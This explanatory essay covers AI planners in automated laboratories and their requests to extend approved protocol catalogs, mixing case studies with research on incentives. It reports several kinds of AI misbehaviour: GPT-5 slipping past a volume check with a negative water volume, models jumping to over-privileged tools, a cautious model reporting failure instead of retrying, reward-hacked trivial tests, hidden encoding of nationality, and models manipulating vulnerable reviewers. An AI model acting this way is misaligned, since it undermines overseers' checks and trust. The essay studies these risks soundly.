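# Requests to add new protocols to an AI planner's approved catalog

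## What is a protocol catalog, and how can it grow?

A protocol catalog is a list of the experimental procedures and materials that an AI planner may use in an automated laboratory. The planner is the AI system that chooses which experiments to run and in what order. People approve each catalog entry in advance, and the laboratory's software blocks anything not on the list, so the catalog is an allowlist. A protocol is a defined experimental procedure, with its steps, materials and permitted settings. An expansion request is a proposal, by the planner or a person working with it, to add a protocol, an input such as a reagent, or a wider range of settings to the catalog.

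Researchers call laboratories of this kind self-driving. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes their basic cycle. Software keeps a record of what has been learned so far, selects the next experiment, and translates that choice into instructions. Machines carry them out, and the results update the record before the cycle starts again. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, a track carries dishes between one-armed robots in glass cases, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026).

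### From a choice to a running machine

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a group in Toronto connected a language model, acting as the planner, to an instrument that separates a chemical sample into its components and identifies them by mass. The model had to find which of six oxidants, at which dose, produced the most of a certain dye. Before it could start, a researcher approved a set of limits: the objective, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells (small reaction vessels on a plate) that the model could sample.

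The model then picked a well and submitted a request. Software on the laboratory's server compared the request with the approved limits. A second program, on the computer that controls the instrument, checked the method against a list of approved methods and made sure the instrument was free. The measurement ran only after these checks, and the new data prompted the model to choose again.

The model made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Most of the 12 were duplicates or conflicted with other work on the instrument. The list was in force throughout, but the planner never tried to use an unapproved method, which is unsurprising for a narrow task with one measurement method. The case shows how the checks work but provides little evidence about what happens when a planner needs something the list lacks.

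The argument for a fixed catalog is that a language model can write a procedure without understanding it. *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that a model's protocol can be correct in form but physically dangerous. It may combine chemicals that give off a toxic byproduct, or send two robot arms into each other. If people have examined every catalog entry beforehand, nobody has to trust the planner's grasp of chemistry when it acts. In the biotechnology magazine GEN, Stanford researcher Le Cong recommends a simpler version, instructing the AI to get human approval for any action not stated in the protocol. This works only if the model follows the instruction, while a check in separate software does not depend on the model following it.

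Advance review covers only what the reviewers looked for. The Toronto checks, for example, control which actions reach the instrument, but Liu and colleagues state that the checks do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous.

A fixed catalog is limiting because research keeps needing new methods. In *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty illustrates this with a comparison from Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly. Automation built for one workflow is like a subway, which moves many people along a fixed route, while the laboratory bench is like a car, because a scientist there can do a different experiment every day. Ginkgo sells flexible automation, so Shetty has a commercial interest in this argument, but her point holds. A catalog contains methods that somebody has already thought of and tested, and a new question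 may need a method that hasn't been developed yet.

### Ginkgo Cloud Lab: a public catalog

Ginkgo Cloud Lab is a web service through which customers, including AI agents, order experiments run by Ginkgo Bioworks' robots. It opened on March 2, 2026. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports three certified protocols at launch. Two made proteins from DNA in a cell extract instead of living cells, and the third printed pictures in fluorescent bacteria. Ginkgo required each protocol to pass a dry run, a wet run and a biological validation before selling it. Customers generally could not order a custom enzyme test at a particular temperature and acidity.

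Kelly started with a short list for commercial reasons. Earlier cloud laboratories had accepted highly customized protocols, and customers tended to blame the laboratory when a badly designed experiment failed. Certification on those grounds is evidence that a protocol works on the machines, but not that it has no unwelcome effects elsewhere. A reader could easily take "certified" to mean both.

The list grew quickly. Public Agent Wiki's *ginkgo-cloud-lab skill (K-Dense scientific-agent-skills)*, a September 2026 copy of a guide for AI agents by the company K-Dense, lists 17 entries, 14 certified and three in beta. Prices run from $25 for a plate of bacterial art to $1,399 for preparing a new target for binding tests. An AI agent can order without using the website. According to *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, Ginkgo Bioworks' own listing for such agents, the agent fetches the list of services, submits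 an order and receives a payment link.

The same listing includes two options beyond the named protocols. One is a page for composing a custom protocol from "atomic modules", which are small standard operations. The other is EstiMate, an AI assistant that prices work. In its launch announcement, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) said a scientist could describe a protocol in ordinary language and get an immediate assessment of whether the current machines could run it, with a price. The company also invited scientists to submit their own protocols for development.

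Open Enzyme's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* reports that in May 2026 a user gave EstiMate, the sales assistant, a link to a project's web page. EstiMate offered a listed protocol at $39 per protein, along with work on 96 constructs in baker's yeast, which matches none of the 17 entries in the September guide. Open Enzyme treats the offer as a marketing message until someone verifies it, which seems right. Still, EstiMate proposed unlisted work even though the user hadn't asked for any particular addition to the catalog.

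Ginkgo's public list is therefore looser than a strict allowlist. A planner confined to the 17 entries works inside a catalog, and access to EstiMate would also let it request additions.

### PUDA: approving the commands instead

A catalog can also contain single machine actions, which people approve and the planner combines into protocols. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which a group in Singapore released in July 2026. Each instrument has a driver, a small program that translates commands into movements of that machine. A command does one thing, such as moving to a position, dispensing a volume or taking a measurement. The AI agent looks up the available commands and writes its own protocol from them. Before anything moves, the software checks that each command exists, that the agent has supplied the required inputs, and that the values are of the right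 type and within the permitted range.

Ginkgo's list contains complete protocols, while PUDA's command catalog contains commands that an agent combines into protocols. A reviewer who approves 17 protocols can read all 17. But if a laboratory approves 20 commands and the agent writes ten-step protocols, there are 20<sup>10</sup> possible sequences, or about ten trillion, before counting any choice of volumes or temperatures. Most would be useless, but nobody can read them all in advance to find the harmful ones.

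Ren and colleagues leave safety to range limits in the drivers, physical interlocks, laboratory procedures and human review, and do not claim that the checks make every command safe. They also suggest that the agent wait for a person's approval before riskier actions such as heating a reactor. The command catalog can grow too. An engineer or an AI coding agent writes a new driver method, and after review and a restart of the service, every later agent can find and use it. Nobody may rewrite a driver during an experiment, but between experiments an AI system can draft an entry that it would then be allowed to use.

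### Four ways to grow

Ginkgo Bioworks' customer contract, *Build Your Own Lab*, defines a protocol as a sequence of recipes, the relationship between those recipes in time or dependency, and the parameters. A catalog can therefore grow through changes to any of these parts, even if no new title appears on the list.

- **A new protocol.** Ginkgo's September list marks protein production in the yeast *Pichia* as new.
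- **A new input.** Existing protocols may now use another material. Ginkgo sells additions of this kind: for $799 per molecule it develops a method for detecting that molecule, which a customer needs before ordering the enzyme test that measures it. The model GPT-5 also proposed new reagents during a protein experiment at the company, according to a February announcement by Ginkgo Bioworks (2026).
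- **A wider range for a setting.** The Toronto researcher raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30.
- **A new freedom to combine entries.** The planner may now run protocols in an order that was closed to it before, or feed the product of one into another.

A new protocol looks like the big change, since it is the only one of the four that makes the list longer. Ginkgo's bacterial art shows why that impression can mislead. The customer supplies a design, a machine places droplets of *E. coli* in seven fluorescent colors, and a camera photographs the result under ultraviolet light. Imagine a planner that may print pictures of exactly 100 dots, each in one of the seven colors. (The dot limits here are invented for the arithmetic.) It can make 7<sup>100</sup> different pictures. Here is what each kind of addition does to that number:

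| Addition | What changes | Possible pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 dots, seven colors | 7<sup>100</sup>, about 3 × 10<sup>84</sup> |
| New protocol | The same pictures, on a second type of plate | 2 × 7<sup>100</sup>, about 6 × 10<sup>84</sup> |
| New input | An eighth color | 8<sup>100</sup>, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> |
| Wider setting | 200 dots | 7<sup>200</sup>, about 10<sup>169</sup> |
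| Freedom to combine | A second layer printed over the first | 49<sup>100</sup>, about 10<sup>169</sup> |

Adding the new protocol doubles the total, while adding the eighth color multiplies it by about 630,000. Allowing two prints on one plate gives every dot 49 possible pairs of colors, which has the same effect as doubling the number of dots, even though the list of protocols, colors and settings hasn't changed.

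Counting outcomes is a crude measure. It would not capture the difference in kind if a new protocol made medicines instead of pictures. The pictures are also all harmless, and what combinations of more dangerous ingredients can do is a separate subject. But a laboratory that reviewed new protocols carefully and approved changes to colors, limits and sequences with little scrutiny would be focusing on the smallest change in the table and overlooking the larger ones.

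A wider setting can also change how a planner behaves. Liu and colleagues replayed their archived measurements to the model under different injection limits. Under tighter limits, it chose wells it predicted would be informative and typically measured the best one around its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and did not reach the best one until the 21st. The 28-injection result comes from a single run, so the pattern may not hold up, but it suggests that a limit can affect how a planner chooses experiments as well as how many it runs.

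### Who asks, and why refusing is hard

Requests to expand the catalog come from three sources. The planner can submit one directly. In the Toronto system, the model drafts a set of limits, and the researcher sees buttons to approve or deny them. After a denial, the model can revise the proposal and resubmit it. A user can also pass on a suggestion from the planner, or make a request to meet a separate need. The Toronto researcher, for example, wanted every well on the plate measured, whether or not the model would have chosen to measure it.

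A relayed suggestion is hard to tell from a separate need because both arrive under a person's name. An order through Ginkgo's channel for AI agents includes the customer's email address, the name of the service and the inputs it requires. These details don't show whether a person or a model thought of the experiment. After a week of discussing results with the planner, a scientist may not be sure either. The distinction still matters because a separate need brings in a purpose from outside the planner's objective, while a relayed suggestion may only serve the objective the planner already has.

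Any request, whatever its source, creates pressure to expand the catalog. Refusing it stops an experiment today, and a particular person can name that experiment, while any harm from approving it is uncertain and probably later. Commercial interest also favors approval. When Ginkgo added an imaging instrument in October 2026, Kelly said in an announcement by Araceli Biosciences and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) that an autonomous laboratory gains value with every top-class instrument added to it. Dozens of scientists send protocols to Ginkgo's laboratory every day.

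There is also some pressure against adding protocols. A protocol that doesn't work embarrasses the laboratory within days or weeks, which is why Kelly began with a short list. But this pressure only discourages additions that fail. Suppose a new solvent gives excellent results but slowly corrodes the seals on shared equipment. The corrosion is a side effect, meaning that it matters to people but isn't part of the planner's objective. The laboratory would see the excellent results within a week, but the seals wouldn't leak until the next year.

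The Toronto researcher's change shows how easily a reasonable request may go through. The researcher made it about 20 minutes after approving the original limits. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. Liu and colleagues themselves report this as a weakness of the design. The campaign ended after 20 injections, so the old limit would have been enough.

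## What did an AI planner ask for when its menu ran short?

The best-documented case of a planner asking for additions is the protein experiment at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. For six months, OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed reactions from a fixed list of ingredients, and Ginkgo's robots ran them. The two companies released the results in February 2026. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work round by round in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. All of them are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

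GPT-5's task was to make a protein without living cells at the lowest cost per gram. The cost to beat was $698 per gram, from the laboratory of the Stanford bioengineer Michael Jewett. Cell-free protein synthesis mixes lysate, the working contents of broken-open bacteria, with DNA that encodes the protein, plus salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the light.

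### One procedure, many recipes

GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file describing one plate of 384 wells. Each file had to satisfy a schema, a set of rules for what it could contain, before any machine started. The rules fixed the plate's layout, its controls and the number of copies of each recipe. They also listed the available reagents and the volumes the model could use. Each reaction held 20 microliters (millionths of a liter). Lysate, DNA and a standard buffer took up nine microliters, and GPT-5 decided what went into the other 11.

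GPT-5 did not control the machine steps. Ginkgo's staff wrote every machine protocol because they wanted the model to explore chemistry instead of debugging robot code. The model's equivalent of a catalog was one procedure, with a list of inputs and a range for each.

Some designs failed the check, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the check was meant to stop "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be carried out by a robot. Smith and colleagues also describe the designs that passed as scientifically valid, but the rules they report cover layout, volumes and stock, not hazards.

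In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, also scored the designs. Its scores were not much use. The best recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two later rounds, when the team dropped the scoring.

### Requests in a notebook

GPT-5 began without any example data. In the first round, called Step 0, the robots tested 7,502 recipes on 146 plates. In its early notebook entries on the results, the model criticized the yields, which varied by more than 40% between copies of the same recipe. Before the model had asked for anything new, the staff responded by diluting some stock solutions and replacing an ingredient that tended to precipitate. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

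Step 1 was smaller, with 32 plates. In many of its entries, GPT-5 suggested reagents that were not on the list. GPT-5 made these suggestions in its comments on the data, not as formal requests, and there were so many that the team asked it to rank them.

The ranking has 20 entries, but some combine several materials, and Smith and colleagues put the total at more than 20 reagents. For each, the model gave a reason and a range of concentrations to try. Much of the list addressed a dominant cost, the nucleotide triphosphates that the reaction uses as building blocks for RNA and as a source of energy. GPT-5 proposed cheaper precursors and ways of recharging spent molecules. Every suggestion was aimed at lowering cost or raising yield, as one would expect from a model with no other objective.

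The team then bought the reagents that were for sale and added them to the list for Step 2 or Step 3. It left out most of the enzymes because it could not buy them. This removed much of what GPT-5 had ranked highest, since at least nine of the 20 entries called for an added enzyme, including four of the top six.

Commercial availability is the only criterion in the paper's main text, though Ginkgo's staff may also have applied ordinary purchasing or safety checks. Availability is an odd criterion on its own, because it would exclude a harmless enzyme that nobody sells but allow a widely sold hazardous solvent. A stricter review would probably have made little difference here, because the additions that reached the best recipes were mostly sugars, salts and pieces of nucleotides.

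At least eight of the proposals ended up in one or more of the six best recipes:

| Ingredient GPT-5 proposed | Best recipes that contain it (of six) | In the Jewett laboratory's recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide monophosphates | 6 | Yes |
| Potassium phosphate | 6 | Yes |
| Glucose | 5 | Yes |
| Guanine | 2 | No |
| Acetyl phosphate | 1 | No |
| Adenosine | 1 | No |
| Catalase | 1 | No |
| Oxaloacetic acid | 1 | No |

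The three most widely used additions were also in the recipe that GPT-5 was trying to beat, and before Step 3 the team gave the model a preprint (an early version of a paper) describing that recipe. Guanine isn't in the recipe, but Jewett's group had reported that guanine and ribose could replace one of the monophosphates. The model proposed monophosphates and phosphate before it saw the preprint, which shows it could identify useful ingredients, though the preprint may have influenced how much it used them later.

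GPT-5's ranking of its requests was a poor guide to what it later used. Acetyl phosphate ranked second but appeared in only one of the six recipes, in a small amount. Potassium phosphate as a buffer ranked 15th, and all six recipes contain potassium phosphate. All six also contain nicotinamide, which was not on the ranked list. A laboratory that approved only the top few requests would have been relying on the model's prediction of what it would use.

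The requests continued after the team had granted some of them. A sample notebook entry in the paper's supplement, from after GPT-5 had received the preprint, still has a section of ideas for future reagents.

### The overfull plate

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates. On one, a conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. On the other, GPT-5 tried to make room for more reagents by overriding the two microliters of standard buffer required in every reaction. The machines added the buffer anyway, so the reactions came out larger than 20 microliters. The team then added a rule to the schema to block the override.

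Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, gives a slightly different account in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. When the team gave GPT-5 the new reagents, "it tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could" by setting the amount of water below zero. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

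A recipe with a negative volume of water can still add up to the right total. The example recipe in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the published code for the schema, lists a volume for every variable ingredient, including 600 nanoliters of water. The volumes add up to exactly 11,000 nanoliters, which is the 11 microliters of free space. Suppose a planner changes the water to minus 600. The other ingredients could then take up 11,600 nanoliters, and the recipe would still pass a check that only adds up the volumes. The robot can't remove water that isn't there, so the well would end up 600 nanoliters too full.

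The buffer story and the water story probably describe the same plate, since Smith and colleagues report only one flaw of this kind. The accounts are harder to reconcile on how heavily GPT-5 used the new reagents. Smith and colleagues write that it used them "relatively sparingly" in Step 2, while Jiao describes it squeezing in as many as possible. The paper is the better guide to what GPT-5 usually did, because it covers a round of 64 plates and Jiao is recalling a striking incident, though the model did use the additions more from Step 3 onward.

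Jiao's account better explains why the volume limit failed. The team had lengthened the list of reagents, but the wells were the same size. More ingredients had to fit in the same 11 microliters, so a limit that nobody had asked to change became the obstacle. In this way, one approved addition can create a need for another. Here GPT-5 wrote a design that exceeded the limit instead of requesting a larger volume, and the check missed it.

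From Step 3, the model could also read the schema. The team allowed this in order to return richer data to the model, but it also meant the model could see the rules its designs had to pass.

### Did the additions help?

GPT-5's cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% below the earlier record, and its yield was 27% higher. The largest improvement came in Step 3, when the team gave the model internet access, a computer, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the preprint. Ginkgo also switched to a better DNA template and improved its lysate. Any of these changes could account for much of the gain.

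Jewett has called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). He also thinks it is hard to know how much his laboratory's published work helped the model.

Step 2 is a somewhat cleaner test because some of the new reagents arrived before the other changes. Costs fell and yields rose in that round. But the model used the new reagents sparingly and also had another round of results to learn from, so the improvement might have happened without the new reagents.

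One figure suggests that one of the additions, adenosine, raised yields. In Step 5, reactions with adenosine had a median yield of 0.279 grams per liter, about double the 0.138 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which recipes received adenosine and may have added it to mixtures that were already good. Removing one addition at a time from the best recipes would show more clearly how much each contributed. Without such a test, a laboratory deciding on the planner's next request can't tell how much the last batch of additions helped.

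### Who reviews requests in other laboratories

GPT-5 had made similar proposals in an earlier project. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, on a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and getting them into bacteria. The model proposed eight to ten reactions per round, which scientists carried out by hand. The team ruled out cell extracts, but otherwise the main limit was what the laboratory had in stock. Reactions that needed custom reagents waited for a later round.

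The best reaction added two proteins, RecA and gp32, that the standard method doesn't use. Together with a simple change in how the bacteria were handled, this reaction made the process 79 times as efficient. GPT-5 then proposed a more active form of RecA, and the team was purifying it when OpenAI published the results. This goes further than the Ginkgo case, where the team added only materials it could buy.

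OpenAI handled the risk mainly in advance, by choosing a harmless experimental system and a narrow task. After that, the staff had little say over individual proposals. The team used fixed prompts and gave the model no scientific guidance, in order to measure what it could do alone. That makes sense for an evaluation, but a laboratory that used the same setup for everyday research would lack a reviewer.

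The same project included a robot that accepts a protocol written in plain English. A language model translates the text into the robot's actions, while a vision system locates the tubes and plates. In one test, the robot ran the standard method and a version that GPT-5 had modified. The modified version did 2.13 times as well as the standard one, compared with 2.39 times when people carried out both. The developers tuned the robot for variants of this one method. But if such a robot could run any protocol someone can describe, there would be no list of protocols to extend, and a reviewer would have to judge each written protocol.

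PUDA, the Singapore system, lets an AI coding agent draft new machine commands. The reviewer then has to judge both the code and the stated purpose of the request, which were written by the same agent.

The number of proposals can also affect which ones a reviewer sees. OpenAI describes a chemistry project in which GPT-5.4, working with a system called Maria AI, generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Human chemists reviewed a small subset. They could reject anything in it, but most of the alternatives had already been dropped in the ranking. At Ginkgo, the model also ranked its own suggestions before the team acted on them.

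### More power than the task needs

These cases show models proposing useful materials, but not whether a model tends to choose more powerful tools than its task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested that with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, health care and databases. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can complete it. Three have ordinary permissions, and three have broader access or bypass safeguards. In one task, the model has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

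The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool works. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one it hadn't tried. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

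Failures strongly affected even GPT-5.2, a fairly careful model. It went straight to a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and measured the effect of failures directly on some of them. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when every tool worked the first time. With the temporary errors, it moved to one too early in 56.6% of tasks.

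Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using unnecessarily powerful tools for harmless ones. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, labeling each tool with how powerful it was. Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 percentage points. But cases in which it tried all three ordinary tools once and then switched to a powerful one rose by 15.1 points, so the label mostly delayed the switch. Adding an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry first worked much better, raising the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

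ToolPrivBench is only indirect evidence about expansion requests, because the models were choosing among tools they already had, in a simulation. Neither group tested the strongest models available by late 2026. A planner with a short catalog will often see an approved method fail. If the same habit carries over to expansion requests, the planner may propose a broader method before it has properly tried the existing one. A reviewer could check by asking how many times the planner had repeated the approved method.

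Even a cautious model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 can prompt a needless request. In most tasks it tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Without extra instructions or labels, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. In a laboratory, such a report could look like a good reason to expand the catalog, when retrying an approved tool would have worked.

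## Why would a planner's requests steer the catalog?

A needless request wastes some of a reviewer's time. More seriously, a planner's requests could together push the catalog in a direction nobody chose. Three processes could do this. In selection, the planner requests whatever most helps its objective, so the catalog grows in that direction. With a learned incentive, the planner knows from training or experience which requests get approved and prove useful. With a deliberate strategy, the planner requests a protocol now because it plans to use it later.

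The requests may look identical whether they result from selection, a learned incentive or a strategy. Selection requires only that the planner's objective leave something out, while a learned incentive requires feedback from past approvals and a strategy requires foresight.

The page *user querying* on Arbital, a website that collected articles on AI alignment, gives an early statement of the problem. It considers an advanced AI that checks possibly harmful plans with its user. One worry it lists is that the AI might, "emergently or deliberately", seek out harmful options that the user will wrongly approve. This could happen without intent if the AI learns to avoid everything that resembles what the user has refused. Its search then concentrates on the remaining options, which still include any harmful ones the user failed to recognize.

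### Selection without intent

Suppose a planner identifies six possible additions to its catalog. Each would bring some gain in the planner's objective, such as a lower cost per gram, and some side effect. The numbers are invented, with gains and side effects on the same scale.

| Candidate | Gain | Side effect | Gain minus side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 2 |
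| D | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The laboratory has time to validate three additions this year, and the reviewer refuses only those with a side effect above 6. The planner requests the three with the largest gains, A, B and C. All three pass, and their side effects total 12. A curator who wanted the largest gain minus side effect would pick A, B and D, giving up three points of gain to reduce the total side effects to 7.

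The planner hid nothing, and the reviewer applied the rule correctly. But the reviewer never compared C with D, because the planner never proposed D. A cumulative limit of 10 would have stopped C, since A and B use 7 and C would bring the total to 12. The planner would then propose D, and the catalog would match the curator's.

The example depends on two conditions. First, the laboratory can add only some of the candidates. If it could validate all six, it would end up with the same catalog in any order, and each candidate is worth having on balance. Second, candidates with larger gains tend to have larger side effects. The three with the largest gains have an average side effect of 4 points, while the other three average a third of a point. If side effects were unrelated to gains, the planner's favorites would on average be no worse than a random choice.

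Protocols that look more efficient to a planner may also cause more problems that its objective doesn't measure, because shifting problems outside the objective can make a protocol look efficient. For example, skipping a cleaning step saves time in today's experiment but leaves residue for the next person who uses the machine. This won't always happen. GPT-5's reagent requests at Ginkgo also served a narrow objective, but the additions it ended up using were mostly ordinary ingredients.

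Economists have studied the same problem in merger control. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) considers an authority that can examine any merger a firm proposes but can't see which other mergers the firm could have proposed. Each merger gives the firm a payoff *u* and consumers a payoff *v*. The authority values the merger at *v* + α*u*, where α is the weight it puts on the firm's interests. If α is 1 and the authority approves every merger for which *u* + *v* is positive, a firm with two such mergers will propose the more profitable one, even if the other is better overall.

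Armstrong and Vickers show that the authority's best rule is to approve a project with payoff *u* only if *v* reaches some minimum, which can depend on *u*. This rule forbids some projects that are good on balance because the firm may then bring a better one. With the six candidates, if the reviewer refuses every side effect above 5, the laboratory loses A, which was worth 3. The planner then requests B, C and D, which are worth 13 together, compared with 12 for A, B and C. The stricter rule helps because D takes A's place. If A had been the only candidate, the laboratory would have lost it and gained nothing.

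The same model can also justify leniency. When finding projects takes effort, approving a few slightly harmful ones can be worthwhile because it encourages the proposer to keep searching. This argument is weaker when the proposer is a language model, which can produce thousands of proposals with little effort.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about selection from experiments on AI agents that write small programs during a task and save them for later ones. Agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with potential security weaknesses in more than 76% of cases. The paper describes how such risks can arise as a byproduct of routine improvement, without an attacker.

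Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured usefulness and harm separately. Their agents saved procedures from past tasks in a library of "skills", roughly a catalog that the agent extends by itself. The growing library made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 tested combinations of agent and update method, and more likely to complete harmful tasks in 17. Anyone who judged the additions by usefulness alone would have missed the harm.

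Mao and colleagues deliberately made half of the learning tasks malicious, and no person reviewed the additions. Their results show that usefulness is a poor guide to safety, but a laboratory can't use them to estimate how quickly its own reviewed catalog would drift.

### When approvals bring rewards

Selection would happen even if the planner never learned from its requests. A learned incentive, however, requires something that makes the planner repeat requests that led to reward. Suppose a company trains a planner on the total results of a year of research. If an approved request makes better experiments possible and those experiments bring reward, training strengthens whatever made the request succeed, which could be sound reasoning or a misleading description.

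Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a method for checking whether such an incentive is possible. You draw a diagram of the agent's decision, its reward and everything in between, with an arrow wherever one thing causes another. If a path of arrows leads from the decision through some variable to the reward, the agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* over that variable, meaning that influencing it is a way to get more reward. For a planner, the path might be:

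wording of the request → reviewer's decision → catalog → later results → reward

The reviewer's decision and the catalog both lie on the path to the planner's reward, so the planner can have an incentive to influence both. If the reward depends only on the experiment in progress, and additions take effect after that experiment ends, the catalog can't affect the reward and the planner has no incentive to influence it.

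Formally, an agent has a control incentive over a variable *X* if giving *X* the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while keeping everything else the same, changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, that is, if E[*U*<sub>X(d)</sub>] ≠ E[*U*], where *U* is the reward.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It might show upsetting posts, for example, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

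The definition deliberately excludes side effects. An agent may change something in every optimal plan, but if that thing has no influence on the reward, the agent has no control incentive over it. Similarly, the planner with six candidates has no incentive to cause side effects, but its requests bring in 12 points of them. A laboratory could therefore check its planner's incentives, find no reason for it to cause harm, and still get a worse catalog through selection.

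The diagrams also can't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. This second limit matters here because each approval changes what the planner can do next.

Whether a system acts on an incentive depends partly on how people train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines this with small learning programs. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system's behavior changes the data it later receives. For instance, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough training.

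In one test, an agent played a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point at the next step. Cooperation was therefore better over time: an agent that always cooperated averaged zero points per step, while one that never did averaged minus one half. But a learner trained to consider only the current step should have refused to cooperate, and the simplest learners almost always refused.

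Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. The replacement step favored agents that benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

A company could create a similar effect without noticing. It might train its planner on one experiment at a time and then, every few months, keep the version whose laboratories had produced the best results. A version that happened to be good at getting requests approved would have more protocols to work with, so it would tend to be kept even though nobody had rewarded it for winning approvals.

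The effect may appear only in capable systems. In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. The additional change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. A laboratory that found no such behavior in a weak planner would have little assurance about a stronger one.

The learners in these 2020 tests were tiny, and the agent in the cooperation game had only one adjustable parameter. Later experiments found related behavior in language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The first step's reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which later rewards also count toward earlier steps, the model learned to write correct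 but very simple tests. Its code passed them easily but did badly on a separate, more thorough set.

This resembles a planner shaping its catalog, because an early choice made the later task easier. The setup was somewhat artificial, though, because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

In another experiment in the same paper, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In one version, a separate, frozen model made the loan decision, and the writer earned approval according to the outcome. The writer learned to sway the frozen model by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary. A planner's request could sway a reviewing program in the same way, even if the program finds nothing objectionable in the text.

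A planner could also learn to manipulate the people who review its requests. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. If a planner similarly manipulated only the reviewers who were easily persuaded, most of its requests would look fine in an audit.

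These results bear on an old disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, they discussed systems that do what people would approve of. Yudkowsky expected strong optimization to find proposals that people would approve by mistake. Christiano thought a system's errors in predicting people would mostly be harmless, but he accepted that something could go wrong if a system optimized its plans to avoid objections, which he thought should never happen.

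They therefore agreed that optimizing for approval could be dangerous, but disagreed about whether a sensible design would do it. Williams and Carroll did this kind of optimization, and they report that developers are increasingly interested in training on users' ratings. This makes Christiano's exception seem more likely than it did in the exchange.

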